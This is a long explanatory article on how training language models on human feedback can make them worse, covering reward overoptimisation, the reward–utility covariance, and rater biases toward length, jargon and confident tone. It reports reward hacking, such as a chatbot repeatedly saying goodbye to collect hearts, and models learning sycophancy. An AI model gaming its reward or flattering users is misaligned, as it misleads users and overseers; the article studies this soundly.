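# When human feedback makes a learned model worse

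## How human judgements change a model, and what counts as worse

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a vast body of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it often ignores instructions, invents facts or writes something unhelpful. To turn it into an assistant, developers collect human judgements of its outputs and train it further to produce more of what people judged to be good. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This extra training usually makes a model more useful, but sometimes it makes the model worse. The model may flatter its users, sound more certain than it should, repeat a few stock answers, or get higher scores while its answers get poorer.

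Developers rely on human judgements because they cannot write down a formula for the quality of an answer. Each response has some true utility by whatever standard the developers care about, but nobody observes it directly. People can, however, say which of two answers they like better. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, gives the practical reason for asking them, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

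### From a rater's choice to a learned reward

The process starts from a model that already follows instructions after a fashion. Developers usually obtain it by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses. The model in this state, before any preference judgement has affected it, is the base model. (Some papers keep that name for the model before SFT.)

The base model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a rater, who may be a paid labeller or an ordinary user, picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of such choices. The prompt asked for the name of the South African president. One model replied "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The rater preferred the second reply. One cannot tell from the choice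 whether the rater valued the correct name, the caution or the extra length, or how strong the preference was. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the missing strength of preference as a drawback of paired comparisons. Lambert notes that both answers may be wrong, since the chosen one is only the better of the two.

The next step turns choices into numbers. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

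P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Developers then take a neural network, often a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, and adjust it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The network's output is the learned reward. Only differences in reward matter, because adding ten points to every response to a prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged, as Liu and colleagues point out. We therefore cannot tell from the comparisons alone whether two answers were both good or both bad.

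From here on the learned reward stands in for the rater, because training needs scores for far more responses than people could read. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential case, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The resulting reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Two labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward models matched a labeller about as well as another labeller did. These figures don't measure how close the labellers were to true utility.

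### From the learned reward to a changed model

In the last stage an optimiser changes the model. The model writes responses, the learned reward scores them, and the optimiser makes the high-scoring ones more probable, over thousands of rounds. Unrestrained, this would push nearly all the probability onto whatever text scores highest, including text unlike anything a rater ever saw, where the score is an extrapolation. Developers therefore attach a price to movement away from the base model. They measure the movement by the KL divergence. Writing π for the trained model and π₀ for the base model,

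KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used. Two identical models are 0 nats apart. If the base model gave an answer a probability of one in ten and the new model always gives that answer, the new model has moved by log 10, or about 2.3 nats. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is meant to keep the model among the kinds of response on which the learned reward is accurate, and to preserve variety in the outputs.

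The whole objective is then to maximise

average learned reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β is the optimisation strength. A larger β makes movement cheaper and so pushes harder towards high reward. If the model could take any distribution over responses whatever, the best one would be

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write β in this way. Many others, Rafailov and colleagues among them, use the letter for the reciprocal, so that in their formulas a larger β means gentler training.

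Under this formula, feedback reweights what the base model already does. A response with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability, however high its score. Between any two responses, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(β × the reward gap). Suppose the base model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and that B scores 2 points higher. At β = 1 the probability of B rises to 45%, and at β = 2 to 86%. The increase is the same whether B is better for users or only looks better to raters, so training helps users in the first case and harms them in the second. With many possible answers, whether users gain or lose depends on how true utility varies together with the exponential weight across the base model's responses.

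Real training only approximates this solution. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that raises the reward on one prompt can alter the answers to others. The common algorithms also stop short of the exact optimum. The formula is still the standard way to reason about the effects of stronger optimisation.

### Two other ways to apply the same pressure

Best-of-N leaves the model's parameters alone. The system draws N responses from the base model, scores each with the learned reward and returns the highest-scoring one. This too amounts to a reweighting of the base model. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) sets the two side by side: RLHF multiplies a response's base probability by an exponential of its reward, and best-of-N multiplies it by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of base responses that score no higher. (That form assumes that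 ties in score are negligible.) Best-of-N therefore depends only on the ranking of the responses, and RLHF depends also on the size of the gaps. For the two-answer example, direct calculation gives these values:

| Method | Probability of B | KL from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 0 |
| RLHF optimum, β = 1 | 45% | 0.41 |
| RLHF optimum, β = 2 | 86% | 1.58 |
| Best-of-4 | 34% | 0.22 |
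| Best-of-16 | 81% | 1.42 |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model is at most log N − (N−1)/N, which earlier papers had treated as the exact value. Even a thousand draws per prompt therefore move the output distribution by at most about 5.9 nats. The paper also shows that the selected response scores a higher reward than a fresh base response at most N/(N+1) of the time, which is 80% for N = 4.

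Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does change the parameters, but it skips the separate reward network. Rafailov and colleagues solved the exponential formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = (1/β) × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + (1/β) × log Z(x)

The term with Z(x) is practically impossible to compute because it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only differences in reward. The remaining formula gives the probability of each recorded choice in terms of the trained and base models, and ordinary gradient descent can raise that probability. In effect, the model's own log-ratio serves as the learned reward. DPO is much simpler to run than RLHF with reinforcement learning, and it did as well or better in the original paper's tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Both methods rely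 on the Bradley-Terry assumption and the same human choices, so an error that the raters share passes into the model with either one.

### The usual result is an improvement

The InstructGPT experiment did much to establish RLHF. Raters preferred the outputs of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. Part of that gain came from the example responses of the SFT stage. InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons against a model of the same size with SFT alone, which is a fairer measure of what the preference judgements added. To check that the result did not depend on the particular people who had supplied the training data, Ouyang and colleagues also used a separate group of labellers, who preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. In tasks such as summarising,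 where the answer should contain only information from the source text, the trained models made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3.

Later systems show similar gains. In Apple's report on its own models, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), RLHF beat SFT by a ratio of 16 wins to 9 losses in human evaluations of multilingual performance. Apple's training also included mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, so the gain did not come from human judgement alone. The benefit can extend beyond style. Lambert writes in *Over Optimization* that learning from preferences alone also improves performance in mathematics and coding.

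### What "adding feedback" can mean

Given this record, it may seem that a developer who has some feedback should always want more. That depends on what the developer adds.

The simplest way to add feedback is to collect more judgements of the same kind, with the same sort of rater answering the same question about the same sort of response. This reduces random error in the learned reward and brings it closer to what raters choose on average, including any mistakes they share. How much it helps depends heavily on which pairs the raters see. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind in two ways. The first method collected all the choices on base-model responses and trained once. The second updated the model as choices arrived and picked the pairs whose outcomes were most informative. With fewer than 20,000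 choices, the second method matched what the first achieved with 200,000. The choices came from a simulator, a larger reward model fitted to real human feedback, so the experiment measures how fast training approaches the simulator's preferences, not whether those preferences were good.

A developer can instead add a new kind of signal. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this with Meta's chatbot, whose users can attach a heart to a reply. They fitted a reward to these hearts and gave it a weight of 0.1 alongside existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the resulting model received 9.7% more hearts than a model trained without the new reward, but its average score on the helpfulness reward fell by 4%. A new signal may add information that the old one lacked, but it can also add errors. Users often leave a heart at the end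 of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one.

The remaining option is to optimise harder on the existing signal, by raising β, N or the weight on one reward. This adds no information about what people want. When Han and colleagues raised the weight on hearts from 0.1 to 0.3, the gain in hearts grew to 28% and the loss in helpfulness score grew to 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% without the heart reward to 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher one. At the higher weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not finished.

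Commercial practice mixes all of these. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's social chat models, with new judgements, refitted rewards and further optimisation along the way. Seven of the eight versions tested on the public increased use of the product relative to the version they were compared with, by up to 19.4% on one measure. This shows that repeated feedback can keep raising a chosen metric in production, but it cannot show which ingredient caused the increases, and time spent with a chatbot is not the same as true utility.

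### What "worse" can mean

In the strictest sense, feedback makes a model worse when the trained model has lower true utility than the base model, so the developer would have done better to collect no feedback. This is hard to demonstrate because true utility cannot be observed. Researchers have to estimate it with fresh human evaluations, tests with known answers, or a stronger reward model whose scores they treat as the truth.

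A model may also become worse than it was earlier in the same training. Asghari and colleagues report that previous methods of continuous training improve for a while and then "tank". They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. A model can fall a long way from its peak and still be better than the base model, so showing that further training hurt does not show that feedback left the model worse than it began. A developer can remedy a fall from the peak by keeping an earlier copy of the model, but needs some measure other than the learned reward to locate the peak, because in overoptimisation the learned reward keeps rising after true utility has started to fall.

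Training on human feedback can also worsen properties that nobody rated. Labellers came to prefer InstructGPT to GPT-3, but its scores fell below GPT-3's on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The labellers' judgements and the test results were both correct because they measured different things. Mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in greatly reduced these drops without lowering the labellers' preference for InstructGPT.

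Finally, a model can become better on average and worse for some of the people who use it. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define the target of RLHF as an average over users, each of whom may value the same response differently. If a change raises the score by 1 point for nine users in ten and lowers it by 5 points for the tenth, the average rises by 0.4. The standard Bradley-Terry fit also assumes that all raters share one set of scores, although Apple found that its graders disagreed on 20–30% of comparisons. Whose judgements enter the data therefore matters as much as how many there are. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as aligned to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers.

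## The covariance that decides whether quality rises or falls

The exponential formula gives the new probability of each response, but a developer wants to know how average quality changes. Let U(y) be any numerical property of a response y, such as its true utility, its length, or a 1 if it contains a false statement and a 0 if not. At any given optimisation strength, further optimisation raises the average of U if U's covariance with the learned reward is positive, and lowers it if the covariance is negative. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when responses with above-average reward tend to have above-average U, and negative when they tend to have below-average U.

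### The rate of change

Take a single prompt, and write π_β for the model that the formula gives at strength β. In logarithms,

log π_β(y) = log π₀(y) + β × r(y) − log Z(β)

Now raise β slightly. The first term on the right stays put and the second grows at the rate r(y). The last term changes at a rate equal to the average reward under the current model, because Z(β) is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(β × r(y)) over all responses. So

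rate of change of log π_β(y) = r(y) − (average of r under π_β)

A response gains probability if it scores above the current average and loses probability if it scores below. Multiplying both sides by π_β(y) × U(y) and summing over responses gives the effect on average quality:

rate of change of average U = average of U × (r − average r) = Cov_β(U, r)

The subscript means the covariance is taken over responses from the current model, not the base model. Shapira and colleagues prove this for any bounded quality.

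If we replace U with the learned reward, the covariance becomes the variance of the reward, which is never negative. The average learned reward therefore rises at every β, as long as the model still produces responses with different scores. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that the KL divergence rises too, at β times the same variance. A developer who watches only these two curves will see both rise whether the responses are getting better or worse for users.

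With many prompts, the relevant number is the covariance within each prompt, averaged over prompts. Checking a learned reward by pooling all the data can therefore mislead. Suppose the reward gives every answer to an easy question the same high score and every answer to a hard question the same low score. It will correlate with quality across the dataset, but training on it will not change the model because the reward is constant within each prompt.

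### The total change at a given strength

The rate describes one moment. Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues gives the whole change between the base model and strength β:

average U under π_β − average U under π₀ = Cov₀(U, exp(β × r)) / Z(β)

Here Cov₀ is the covariance over base-model responses, exp(β × r) is the weight training gives each response, and Z(β) is the average of that weight over base-model responses. The identity follows because the average of U under π_β equals the base average of U × exp(β × r), divided by Z(β). Subtracting the base average of U leaves the covariance divided by Z(β). *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) states the same identity for true reward.

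The base model thus determines the outcome at every β, but the reward enters as exp(β × r). This is close to 1 + β × r only when β is small, and the change in average U is then about β × Cov₀(U, r). By Theorem 2, if Cov₀(U, r), averaged over prompts, is positive, then average U exceeds its base value at every positive β up to some strength β₀. The theorem does not give the size of β₀.

Theorem 3 covers best-of-N. Let F(y) be the share of base responses that score no higher than y (the quantity written U in the earlier formula for best-of-N). Then

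average U under best-of-N − average U under π₀ = N × Cov₀(U, F^(N−1))

With two draws, the change in quality is twice the covariance between quality and rank. With 100 draws, the weight F^99 is about 0.37 for a response at the 99th percentile and almost zero for one at the median. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the quality of the few per cent of responses that score highest. The theorem assumes that two draws never tie for the highest score.

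### Traits that a response either has or lacks

Suppose U is 1 for responses with some trait and 0 for the rest, and that a share p of base responses have it. Theorem 1 then becomes

change in the share = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z(β)

where m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) among base responses with the trait, and m₀ is the same average among those without it. The trait spreads if m₁ exceeds m₀.

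The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and is zero at 0 and 1, so moderate optimisation barely changes a base model that is already nearly certain. In the earlier two-answer example, a 2-point reward advantage at β = 1 raised answer B from 10% to 45%. The same advantage raises a trait that starts at 0.1% only to 0.7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base model confident in its own knowledge is effectively protected from learning to agree with users' mistakes. That holds only while the gap between m₁ and m₀ is modest. The gap grows exponentially with β, and at β = 4 the same reward advantage raises the trait from 0.1% to 75%.

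The average reward of each group also doesn't determine whether optimisation makes a trait more or less common. In a case like those Shapira and colleagues construct, every response with the trait scores 1, while 99% of the others score 0 and 1% score 3. Responses with the trait have a much higher average reward, 1 against 0.03, and weak optimisation makes them more common. Above β ≈ 2.25, the trait is rarer than in the base model because the few responses that score 3 have become much more probable. Stronger optimisation therefore helps here if the trait is harmful, but the same mechanism can equally work against the user.

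### A rare bad response with the highest score

Consider a prompt with three possible responses. A is useless, B is good, and C is a polished fabrication that does real harm.

| Response | Base probability | True utility | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | −3 | 3 |

For the base model, average utility is 0.40 × 1 + 0.01 × (−3) = 0.37 and average reward is 0.40 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 0.43. The average of their product is 0.40 × 1 + 0.01 × (−9) = 0.31. The covariance is therefore 0.31 − 0.37 × 0.43 = 0.15 and the correlation is 0.46, so by this measure the learned reward is a decent guide to utility.

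To find the model at β = 0.5, multiply the base probabilities by 1, exp(0.5) and exp(1.5). This gives 0.590, 0.659 and 0.045, which sum to 1.294. Dividing by the sum gives the new probabilities. The other rows follow in the same way:

| β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Average learned reward | Average true utility | Covariance under the current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 40.0% | 1.0% | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
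| 0.42 | 47.8% | 49.3% | 2.9% | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 45.6% | 51.0% | 3.5% | 0.61 | 0.41 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 31.4% | 57.9% | 10.7% | 0.90 | 0.26 | −0.62 |
| 2 | 7.8% | 39.0% | 53.2% | 1.99 | −1.21 | −2.00 |

At first, most of the probability that leaves A goes to B, and utility rises. But C's probability grows by a larger factor, since each unit of β multiplies its odds relative to B by exp(2), or about 7.4. C contributes −9 times its probability to the covariance: −0.09 in the base model, −0.31 at β = 0.5 and −0.96 at β = 1. The covariance reaches zero near β = 0.42, where utility peaks. Learned reward rises throughout, but utility drops below its starting level near β = 0.74, when the model has moved only 0.12 nats.

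Theorem 1 gives the same result from the base model alone. At β = 1, utility has a covariance of −0.21 with exp(r) under the base model, although its covariance with r is +0.15. Dividing −0.21 by Z = 1.88 gives a change of −0.11, which lowers utility from 0.37 to 0.26. Extending the initial slope of +0.15 in a straight line would have predicted 0.52.

Best-of-N also eventually lowers average utility on these responses, but later. Theorem 3 does not apply exactly because two draws can be the same response, but we can calculate average utility directly. The chance that C is absent from N draws is 0.99^N, and average utility is 4 × 0.99^N − 0.59^N − 3. It peaks at 0.73 with five draws, falls below the base level at 18 draws and reaches −1.54 at 100. The peak is higher than with RLHF because, under best-of-N, C is no more likely to be chosen when it beats B by two points than when it beats B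 by a tenth of a point.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, built a similar situation with real text. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made a learned reward agree with the true one except among the top scorers, where they reversed the relation. True reward under best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew. They also studied a softer version of best-of-N, which picks one of the N responses at random with a bias towards high scores. If its true reward peaks at an intermediate strength of this bias, the covariance between true reward and the rank of the learned reward is zero there. With the bias set to that strength, the softer method gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached around 50, even when the two rewards disagreed on only the top 5% of responses.

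The covariance can also change sign more than once. If the example includes a fourth response with a base probability of one in a billion, a utility of 10 and a reward of 6, average utility rises, falls and then climbs towards 10. The final climb happens only at strengths well beyond the point where C comes to dominate.

### How far a positive correlation can be trusted

A positive correlation on the base model thus guarantees improvement only for small steps. The correlation is also easy to overestimate, because a sample of 100 base responses has a 37% chance of containing no C, and the learned reward and true utility agree perfectly on A and B.

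In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this gap. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with true reward on the base model's behaviour, and they define reward hacking as optimising a proxy in a way that leaves true reward lower than the base model's. In one of their simulations, self-driving cars earned reward for the average speed of traffic. Under normal human driving, higher speeds go with shorter journey times. The optimised cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved fast while everyone else waited.

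They found the same pattern in RLHF, using a large reward model as the true utility and a smaller one as the learned reward. The base model's true reward was 16.37. Optimisation without any penalty for moving away from the base model lowered it to 9.16, while the best KL penalty they tried, which they chose using the true reward, raised it to 16.81.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much movement a given correlation can justify. Let ρ be the correlation on the base model, and measure each gain in standard deviations of that quantity under the base model. Then

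gain in true utility ≥ (1/ρ) × [gain in learned reward − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) under the trained model, minus 1. It responds much more strongly than the KL divergence to responses whose probability has multiplied many times over, as C's has. For the three responses, the right-hand side stays positive until β ≈ 0.74, exactly where utility falls below its starting level. With more responses the bound is usually more pessimistic than the truth, and there are cases where it never rises above zero although an improvement is possible.

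### What the derivation assumes

The results for RLHF assume that training reaches the exact optimum of its objective. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that any other model falls short of the best objective value by its KL divergence from the optimum, divided by β. A model with a small shortfall is therefore close to the predicted one, but its quality can still differ noticeably. In the example at β = 1, the objective is 0.43 for the base model and 0.63 at the optimum. A model that reaches 0.62 is 0.01 nats from the optimum, and its average utility can be about 0.17 above or below the predicted 0.26. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that limited model capacity and computing power may alter the effects they predict. Their theorem on best-of-N doesn't need this assumption, because it describes the sampling procedure itself.

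The learned reward must also stay fixed while β varies. If developers collect new judgements and refit the reward between rounds, the identity still holds within each round, with that round's starting model as the base, but no single curve describes the whole process.

Finally, U must be a property of individual responses, such as accuracy, length or harm to the reader, so that the model's quality is the average of U over its responses. Variety is a property of the whole distribution of responses, and we cannot use the covariance to determine how such properties change.

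## Rater errors that more data does not remove

Whether optimisation helps depends on how the learned reward varies with true utility, and many of the learned reward's errors come from the raters. Some are random, as when a rater misreads a sentence, clicks the wrong button or guesses. Others are systematic, because raters as a group favour some feature, such as length, whether or not it makes an answer better.

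Suppose each rater picks the better of two answers 60% of the time. A majority of 101 raters picks it about 98% of the time. If a shared bias lowers each rater's chance to 40%, a majority picks the better answer only about 2% of the time.

In Bradley-Terry terms, let b be the amount by which raters overvalue a response. They choose as though its score were U + b, where U is its true utility on the same scale, and with enough varied comparisons the learned reward converges on that sum. A larger dataset removes the scatter around U + b but leaves b in place. For a single prompt the covariance from the previous section becomes

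Cov(U, r) = Var(U) + Cov(U, b)

Weak optimisation therefore still helps when the raters' bias is unrelated to quality. Optimisation does harm from the outset only if raters overvalue poor answers so strongly that the second term outweighs the first.

### What random mistakes cost

Let p be the chance that a rater prefers the better answer, and suppose that accidents reverse a share f of all labels. The chance that the label favours the better answer is then

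1/2 + (1 − 2f) × (p − 1/2)

As long as the fraction of labels reversed, f, is below one half, the better answer keeps its lead, but the lead shrinks as f grows. With a quarter of the labels reversed, the lead halves, so a developer needs roughly four times as many labels for the same certainty. With 40% reversed, the lead falls to a fifth of its original size, and the developer needs about 25 times as many.

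Randomly reversed labels also shrink the gaps in learned reward. If one response's true reward is 2 points higher than another's, raters prefer it 88% of the time. With a quarter of the labels reversed, that falls to 69%, and the fitted gap falls to 0.8 points. If reversals are equally common on all questions, a higher β compensates for this. If raters guess more often on difficult questions, the gaps shrink most on those questions, and training gives them too little weight.

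Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a related result for DPO and similar methods. In their model, the network's internal representations of prompts cluster around two directions, one for each correct label, and each label is reversed at random with probability f. If the clusters are well separated, the trained model ranks almost all new pairs correctly for any f up to one half minus a margin proportional to √(log N / N), where N is the number of labels. The square root is 0.083 for a thousand labels and 0.004 for a million. At f = 1/2, the labels contain no information and the expected error rate is 50%. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular dataset from Anthropic, are noisy. Under their theorem, a model trained on a large dataset can still rank almost all new pairs correctly with that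 much noise, provided that the reversals are independent of what the responses contain.

### Length

Raters' preference for long answers depends on content. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied this preference in three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions, and Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains artificial preferences. A model wrote one reply under a helpful prompt and another under an unhelpful one, and the first counts as preferred.

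For each dataset, they counted how often the preferred response was the longer one. They then trained a reward model and measured how its scores correlated with length across eight responses to the same prompt. Finally, they ran RLHF and compared responses of similar length from before and after training to see how much of the gain in reward remained.

| Dataset | Longer response preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Share of reward gain not due to length |
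|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27% |

On WebGPT, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments), and this growth accounted for almost all of the gain in learned reward. The human raters had favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward model made that preference dominant. Singhal and colleagues tracked the model's predictions during training and found that its confidence stayed low on most pairs. When its confidence was high, it usually scored the longer response higher, including in most of the cases where it was wrong.

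Researchers tried to remove the bias toward longer responses by discarding comparison pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. On WebGPT this eliminated the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed. The method worked on Stack, where the model trained with the balanced data wrote shorter responses than the ordinary RLHF model (148 tokens against 257) and won 57% of comparisons against it.

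Another experiment replaced the learned reward with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model won 56% of comparisons with the SFT model, while ordinary RLHF won 58%. The judges were language models, which may favour length. But such a preference can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight SFT responses won only 48% of comparisons, even though those responses were longer still.

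### Formatting, jargon and vagueness

A preference for longer answers can be reasonable, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. To tell whether raters prefer the length itself or the added content, researchers have to change one feature and hold the content fixed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the majority vote determined which answer was preferred. Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, scored the same pairs.

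The reward models gave the version with lists a higher score in 89.5% of pairs. People liked the lists too, and disagreed with the models on only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance. Disagreement averaged 39.4% across all five features. Some of that is random error, since a majority of three people is a noisy standard. But random error doesn't explain why, on average, having more of a feature correlated negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

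The training data suggest a reason. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response contained jargon, it was labelled the better one 54.4% of the time; the share was 65.5% for lists. In ordinary answers, technical terms often accompany expertise, so an answer with jargon may win for its content, and a reward model fitted to such pairs can learn to reward the jargon itself. People stopped favouring jargon once the content was the same, though Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that an isolated feature may also be easier to notice. If the first explanation is right, the bias comes from the selection of pairs, not from the raters' taste. Adding more pairs of the same kind would preserve it, while adding pairs that differ only in jargon could correct it.

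Training can also weaken a bias towards style. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared a small reward model before and after training on the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 label each text's features and estimated how many points each feature added to the reward. The effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to +2.09, and that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Some sensitivity to tone remained. When they reworded a sample of the texts without changing the meaning, the share of pairs that the model ranked as the human raters had fell from 74% to 71%. Its odds of a new error rose by 13% where the rewording had made the preferred text less positive.

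### Confident tone

Raters' own errors show most clearly in work on tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the responses, and the three researchers carefully checked a subset of about 60 responses per style themselves. Leaving out refusals, they obtained these rates of factual error:

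| Style | Responses marked wrong by crowdworkers | Responses marked wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order to the researchers. The researchers found the assertive responses wrong twice as often as the cautious ones, partly because the cautious ones were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers found less than a third as many errors in the assertive responses as in the cautious ones. The exact rates are uncertain because so few responses per style were checked, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be explained by sampling.

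A separate group scored the overall quality of the responses, and these scores had a correlation of 0.68 with perceived assertiveness. The correlation does not establish whether assertiveness raised the scores, because good answers may sound more confident.

Agreement among raters does not rule out such a bias, because raters who all overlook the same errors will agree. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of crowdworkers, agreement on factual errors was good, at 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Changing the question had more effect. When people had to check for specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores tracked those errors more closely.

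### Praise that depends on the learner

Researchers found systematic errors in human feedback before they applied it to language models. In early experiments, a person watched an agent act and rewarded or punished it directly. If the trainer praises each good step and the task ends at the goal, an agent that treats praise as an ordinary reward and maximises the total does better by walking in circles than by reaching the goal.

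Trainers also give the same action different feedback at different times. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports that people's numerical feedback depends on how the agent currently behaves. According to the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), the evidence came from people who watched agents with preset good, average or bad behaviour. A trainer may praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punish it once the agent can do better. If this feedback is averaged into one fixed score for the action, the score depends on when the trainer gave the feedback, and collecting more feedback does not remove that dependence.

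The 2017 paper therefore introduced COACH, an algorithm that treats feedback as a judgement of whether an action is better or worse than the agent's current behaviour. Its designers used it to teach a small wheeled robot several tasks. Paired comparisons avoid part of the problem because the rater judges both responses at the same time, so any shift in standards that affects both equally cancels out.

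### Why choices alone cannot reveal a bias

A developer cannot estimate a bias from the raters' choices and subtract it, because the choices determine only the sum U + b. If raters favour a long answer by 0.5 points, their labels will be the same whether the answer is better by 0.5 or is no better and they overvalue length by 0.5.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour, mistakes included. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. For example, one planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. So even an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation cannot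 infer the reward function from behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out that absurd planner. Suppose planner p and reward R explain the behaviour. Let −p be the planner that, given any reward, acts as p would given the negative of that reward. Then −p combined with −R produces the same behaviour, and its description needs only two extra minus signs. An account in which raters seek good answers is thus hardly simpler than one in which they seek bad answers and consistently fail. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that absurd accounts are often simpler than realistic ones, because a full description of human biases is long.

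They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, which we cannot derive from observation. Hosking and colleagues made such an assumption when they treated their own careful checks as more accurate than the crowdworkers' marks. The assumption is sensible, but the marks alone could not have justified it.

RLHF normally assumes that b = 0, which is never exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how much a slightly wrong model of a person distorts the inferred reward. They first show that when actions are continuous, the distortion can be large. For any dataset, they can construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in KL divergence, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half of the largest possible value.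 The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, and Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice.

Their second theorem adds a condition: the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards at a rate of at least c as the reward's parameters change. Then

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's

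A better model of the person therefore lowers the upper bound on the error. Experiments on simple navigation tasks and a game of landing a spacecraft were consistent with this more hopeful result. However, a neural network fitted to preferences may not meet the condition for the bound, and collecting more observations does not lower the bound.

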